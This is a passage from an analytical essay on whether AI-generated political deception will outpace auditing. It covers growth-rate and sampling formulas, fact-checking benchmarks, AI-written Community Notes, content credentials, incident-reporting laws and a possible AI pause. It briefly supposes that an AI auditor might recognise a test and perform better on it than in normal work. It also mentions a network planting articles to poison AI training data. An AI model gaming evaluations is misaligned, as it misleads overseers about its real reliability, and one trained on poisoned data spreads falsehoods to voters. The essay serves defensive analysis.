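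To estimate roughly how large an effect the video could have had, suppose that all 850,000 views came from different Texas voters, and that one in a hundred switched from Talarico to his opponent. Both assumptions are generous, since many viewers probably lived elsewhere or would never have voted for Talarico. The 8,500 switched votes would change the margin by 17,000, or about 0.2 percentage points if turnout were similar to the 2022 midterms, when about eight million Texans voted. That could decide only an extremely close race, but some races are that close, and a survey of a few thousand voters could not detect so small a change.

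### The cases nobody caught

All these figures come from operations that someone discovered. They probably over-represent careless operators, such as the Russians who described their work to an American company's chatbot, and campaigns large enough to attract attention. The undiscovered operations might therefore be more skilful than the known ones, or too small to matter much, and we cannot tell from the record which is more common.

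Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Auditors could compare the lists of two independent teams in the same way:

estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both

If one team found 30 operations, another found 20, and six were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100. The teams would know of 44 between them and have missed 56. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the same easy cases, which enlarges the overlap and lowers the estimate. For this to work, companies would have to share their lists, including unpublished cases. Meta's and OpenAI's investigations of Iranian operations had at least one invented writer in common, which suggests that such a comparison is possible.

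## Calculating whether deception would outgrow auditing

P5, the premise that auditing grows more slowly than deception, compares two rates of growth. Auditors who can check all of today's deceptive material will eventually fall behind if that material doubles faster than their capacity does. How soon they fall behind depends on how much spare capacity they have now and on the difference between the two rates.

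### How long auditors would stay ahead

Let Dg be the doubling time of deceptive output and Da the doubling time of auditing capacity, both in months. If output starts at a tenth of capacity, it has to gain on capacity by a factor of 10, which is log₂(10), or about 3.32 doublings. It gains 1/Dg − 1/Da doublings every month, so it overtakes auditing after

months = log₂(10) ÷ (1/Dg − 1/Da)

Nobody has measured either rate for political deception, so the cases in the table are only illustrations.

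| Output doubles every | Auditing doubles every | Output overtakes auditing after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24 months | 16 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 80 months |
| 24 months | no growth | 80 months |
| 4 months | 4.5 months | 120 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | never |

Deceptive output that doubles only every two years will still eventually exceed what auditors can check if their capacity never grows. If output doubles every four months but auditing tools improve almost as fast, output takes ten years to exceed auditing capacity. Fast AI progress therefore need not outpace auditing that grows with it.

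Giving auditors a tenfold larger lead would only double the time they stay ahead. In the first case, if output started at a hundredth of auditing capacity instead of a tenth, it would overtake that capacity in 32 months instead of 16. Once output is ahead, the gap widens quickly. A year after falling behind in the first case, auditors could handle only about 18% of the material.

The weakest assumption is that both rates stay constant. Deceptive material matters only if someone sees it, and people have limited time to read, so the amount that reaches them can't double forever. But AI could replace one message for a million readers with a million different messages, which would give auditors far more to check without adding to anyone's reading.

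Amdahl's law limits auditing too. If human judgement makes up a fifth of the work, AI can increase auditing capacity at most fivefold. With output doubling every four months, auditors with fixed capacity would fall behind after 13 months. Getting the full fivefold increase on the first day would delay that by only nine months.

### Why auditors don't have to read everything

The formula treats auditing as a matter of checking every item, but a random sample can reveal that a platform has a problem. If a share p of the items is deceptive, the chance that a random sample of n items contains no deceptive ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5%, auditors need a sample of

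n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If 1% of items are deceptive, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one, whether there are a million posts or a billion. If only 0.01% are deceptive, auditors need to sample about 30,000 items for the same chance. At one item a minute, one person could check the smaller sample in about five hours and the larger one in about 62 working days.

A deceiver who floods a platform becomes easier to detect. If deceptive content rises from 0.01% to 1% of the total, auditors need a sample only a hundredth as large to find it.

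After auditors find one deceptive item, someone still has to trace the account behind it and look for others. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every deceptive item they check. If they miss half, they need to check 598 items instead of 299. A checker who wrongly flags 1% of honest items would also raise about 300 false alarms in a sample of 30,000 that contains about three deceptive items.

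Auditors can do better than random sampling by starting with posts that people already doubt. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X does this for its user-written notes. The shortest list of candidates, posts for which several users had requested a note, averaged 428 posts a day and included 24% of the posts that received a helpful note from a human writer. The longest list, which added posts that a single user had questioned, had about 24,000 posts a day and included 73%.

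This is an efficient way to find deception that makes people suspicious, but it would probably miss quiet campaigns such as the Iranian operation's newspaper columns.

### Where sampling fails

Auditors can't sample private chats, campaign texts or conversations with AI assistants because these are mostly closed to outsiders. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* warns that people who lose trust in public platforms may move into closed groups, so the share of political talk that auditors can sample could shrink. Researchers could ask volunteers to share their messages, but volunteers are not a random sample, and a careful deceiver could avoid the kind of people who volunteer.

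Sampling also doesn't help auditors disprove a claim any faster. An allegation about a candidate's foreign bank account might take three weeks to check because the records are in another country. If it appears two weeks before an election, auditors won't finish checking it in time, even if they find it on the first day.

Deceivers could choose claims of this kind. If the average check took eight hours instead of one, auditing capacity would fall to an eighth, a loss of three doublings. Auditors whose capacity doubles every two years would need six years to recover.

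The third problem is that deceivers can learn from the audit. The swarm forecast predicts that they will train their agents to imitate the patterns of real protest movements. They could also publish many kinds of message, see which ones platforms remove, and make more of the others. Auditors would then recognise a shrinking share of the deception while the total stayed the same, and they could mistake a low count in their sample for success.

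### What AI can do for fact-checkers

AI could raise auditing capacity by checking facts. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. It scored the models with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model gives a claim the wrong rating.

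Standard models without outside help scored about 0.1 to 0.3, while random guessing would score around 0.15. Models that reason before answering did little better. Web search added 0.50 to the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search.

The best score rose to 0.90 when the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles. These summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and the right article was almost always among those supplied, so the models mostly had to match each claim to an answer a person had already worked out. Such matching is still useful, because one false claim may circulate in thousands of versions and AI could apply a single human check to all of them. But the score is much weaker evidence that AI could check a claim nobody has investigated, and the researchers did not test breaking news.

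The models in that test are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably score higher. But automated fact-checking systems still had difficulty finding the right evidence in August 2026. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov et al., 2026) compared nine systems on four sets of claims. The best system on one set of scientific claims scored 0.70 there but only 0.31 on climate claims. Giving the systems evidence that people had selected, instead of letting them search for it, raised their accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points.

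In politics, the decisive evidence may not be online. No search could have found Zyon Lewis's denial that he was the man in the Talarico video before somebody phoned him.

Tests of ordinary chatbots in August gave conflicting results. NPR and NewsGuard asked them about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. That month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims, both before and after it published its own checks. A missing fact-check therefore can't be the only reason chatbots repeat falsehoods.

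### Notes that AI writes and people judge

The best evidence on AI-assisted auditing in real use comes from X, which has let outside developers run AI note writers since September 2025, though people still decide which notes appear. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran such a writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all rated the AI's notes higher on average. Moderates liked them most, rating them about ten points higher on a scale of 0 to 100.

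The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where auditors may need the most help. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes were written before the AI's, largely because X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them.

X's own AI writer has since become faster. Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme, report that in June 2026 it proposed the first note on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one. It wrote 52% of the notes that raters found helpful. The daily number of helpful notes from human and AI writers combined rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

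That growth means doubling about every 14 months, which is one of the few measured rates we can put into the formula. Deceptive output would overtake this kind of auditing after about 19 months if it doubled every four months, but only after more than 20 years if it doubled once a year. The rise in auditing came in the year when X introduced AI writers, however, so it may be a one-time jump.

Human attention is most likely to limit how many notes can be approved. A note needs about ten ratings to appear, and more than half of the notes without a verdict had fewer. The AI writer needs fewer ratings because it chooses posts carefully and withdraws notes that early raters dislike. It wrote 52% of the helpful notes with only 22% of all ratings. If every helpful note took as few ratings, today's raters could approve about 2.4 times as many, little more than one further doubling. To go beyond that,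 X would need more volunteers or would have to rely less on human judgement.

The ratings also measure whether people accept a note, which is related to accuracy but not the same. An AI that learns from them may avoid true corrections that one side rejects. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a system, introduced in February, that also involves people earlier. X's Grok model drafts a note and contributors suggest improvements.

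### Anthropic's experience with code review

Software companies already have to keep their checking in step with their output. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as the amount of code per engineer rose eightfold. The company now has Claude review every proposed change before it goes in. In a test on past changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

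A reviewer can be very useful and still fail to keep up. If eight times as much code brought eight times as many bugs, catching a third of them would leave more than five times as many as before. The reviewer would have to catch seven out of eight to keep the number steady. In practice it would probably catch more than a third, because the bugs in the test had already got past skilled engineers and may have been unusually hard to spot.

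AI can also move the bottleneck to another step. In a project to secure important software, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks, and repairing them became the slowest part of the work. AI auditors might similarly produce long lists of suspicious accounts that platforms and publishers take months to deal with.

Political auditing is harder still, because a bug doesn't change to avoid the reviewer.

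### Who checks the AI checkers

Automated auditors also need auditing. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 test in which the newest models from four leading companies had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, where an error meant adding something that the document they were given did not support. At the lower rate, an AI that wrote 1,000 fact-checks a day would produce about 65 with unsupported claims.

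Courts have already dealt with such errors. A public database cited in the same paper lists 2,292 court cases in more than 40 countries that involved invented or suspect AI content. In September, a US federal appeals court proposed requiring a person to verify the quotations and citations in any filing prepared with AI. Election auditors could adopt the same rule, but human checking would again limit their speed.

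People might not trust the verdicts even if they are accurate. DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's search models mostly cited reliable outlets with left-leaning audiences. This could reflect a bias in the models or a difference in which outlets publish fact-checks. Either way, voters on the right would have a reason to doubt the verdicts.

Deceivers might also corrupt the material that AI auditors learn from. The swarm forecast describes a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently to get the articles into the training data of AI models.

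Companies should not be the only judges of their own tools. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports an independent test in which Full Fact staff asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive civic subjects, but some presented outdated information as current or changed their answers. People scored the answers by hand, so this method would be hard to extend to millions of claims.

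Writing the answer key can be difficult too. *DeepFact* (2026), which tests AI fact-checkers, reports that its experts' first labels were 60.8% accurate on claims whose answers the researchers already knew. Three rounds of rechecking raised this to 90.9% and took only about a third of the experts' total effort.

An outside body could use the sampling formula to test an automated auditor on planted deceptions. If the auditor catches all of 299 randomly chosen deceptions, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of that kind. The required sample size doesn't depend on how much material the auditor handles, so a small human staff could supervise a very large automated system.

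The test would measure detection only of the kinds of deception planted in it, which would not include methods that deceivers had only just invented. An AI that recognised the test might also perform better on it than in ordinary work. The testers would need to keep adding examples from recent campaigns and disguise them well.

### Checking accounts instead of claims

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by asking who is posting instead of whether each claim is true. The swarm forecast recommends that platforms continuously look for accounts whose coordination is unlikely to be a coincidence. Officials then don't have to decide what is true, and one finding can expose thousands of messages at once. The forecast presents such checks as a way to make campaigns more expensive and more likely to be caught, not as a way to stop all of them.

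Accounts could limit deceivers in the way that human judgement limits auditors. AI lowers the cost of writing but not of verified accounts. If a platform charged $5 a month per account, a campaign with 10,000 accounts would pay $50,000 a month, however little its messages cost. That would discourage a small group, but a government could easily afford it.

Stricter identity checks would also hurt honest people. Millions of internet users have no identity documents, and dissidents and whistleblowers may need to stay anonymous. The forecast suggests letting people prove they are human without revealing their names to the public, though criminals could still hijack or buy verified accounts. Platforms may also be reluctant to act, since fake accounts raise the activity figures that bring in advertising money.

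The forecast proposes an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would share evidence between countries. It would publish verified reports of campaigns, which could help counter operations that move from one platform or country to another.

### Labels that show where a file came from

Content credentials, the main standard for provenance labels on images and videos, attach a signed record of a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. A computer can check the signature almost instantly, so this kind of auditing can grow as fast as the number of files.

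Using the records is voluntary, and screenshots and most uploads remove them (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Many AI tools do attach them. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), test files from Google's, OpenAI's and Adobe's tools carried them before upload. The greater weakness is how platforms handle the files after upload.

Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos to five platforms for an audit published in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. In an earlier audit, in October 2025, Indicator had found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts. The news standards body IPTC pointed out that, in the new audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Reliable labelling is therefore possible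 when the generator and the platform both support it.

With labelling this patchy, a missing label is only weak evidence that an image isn't AI-made. Suppose a fifth of the images on a platform are AI-made. If the platform labels a third of those, an unlabelled image still has about a 14% chance of being AI-made. If it labels two thirds, the chance is about 8%. Public detection tools don't make up for the missing labels. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for six of thirteen AI companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

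Even perfect labels would miss a lot of political deception. A group can use a freely available model that attaches no record, and a genuine video can mislead when someone lies about where it was filmed. A label on images would not have exposed the Iranian operation's invented writers either. Newsrooms and election offices have a reason to keep the record intact, so credentials are more promising as a way for them to prove that their own material is genuine.

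### Deadlines for reporting incidents

New York and California have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours (New York State Senate, 2026), and California's gives them 15 days (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Both periods begin only once the developer discovers the incident or, in New York, has good reason to believe that one has occurred.

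A shorter reporting deadline therefore does little about a campaign that nobody has noticed. Reporting after three days instead of 15 would have cut less than 3% from the 15 months that the Iranian operation went unexposed. In the last two weeks before an election, however, those 12 days could decide whether voters hear about a deception before they vote.

Neither law was written for political deception. A "critical safety incident" must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that increases such a risk. Catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, so a model misleading ten million voters would probably not count as an incident.

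The public would not see the individual reports either, because both states exempt them from public-records requests. Each state will publish an anonymized summary every year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The exemption protects trade secrets and security, but a newspaper that had unknowingly published articles by invented writers would not find that out from the summaries.

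Lawmakers could instead require AI companies to warn affected publishers and election offices soon after finding an influence operation. The Iranian operation's articles kept appearing for weeks after OpenAI banned its accounts, which a warning within 72 hours might have prevented. The companies would need protection for honest mistakes, since a false warning could damage a real writer.

### Slowing the development of frontier AI

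Governments and companies could also try to slow deception by slowing the most advanced AI systems, which would lengthen the doubling time for output in the formula. If output doubled every eight months instead of four, and auditing capacity still doubled every 24, output would take 40 months to overtake auditing instead of 16. Auditors would gain the same delay if output still doubled every four months but their capacity doubled every six.

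A pause would delay the date when output overtakes auditing by less than a lasting slowdown would. If output stopped growing for a year while auditing continued to double every 24 months, that date would come about 14 months later. The pause itself accounts for 12 of those months, and the growth in auditing during it adds roughly two more.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay argues that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. The company expects it would take part if the other leading developers did so and everyone could verify that they had. A pause by one company would mostly change which company led.

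Verification is the difficult part of an agreement to pause AI training. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, that it uses general-purpose equipment, and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Nuclear inspections took decades to develop. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

Even a successful slowdown might have a limited effect on political deception. Deceivers could keep adding accounts and training freely available models to be more persuasive, even if the most advanced models stopped improving. A slowdown would also delay better tools for auditors. It would therefore do more to prevent a sudden jump in the ability to deceive than to stop the steady growth of deception with existing models.
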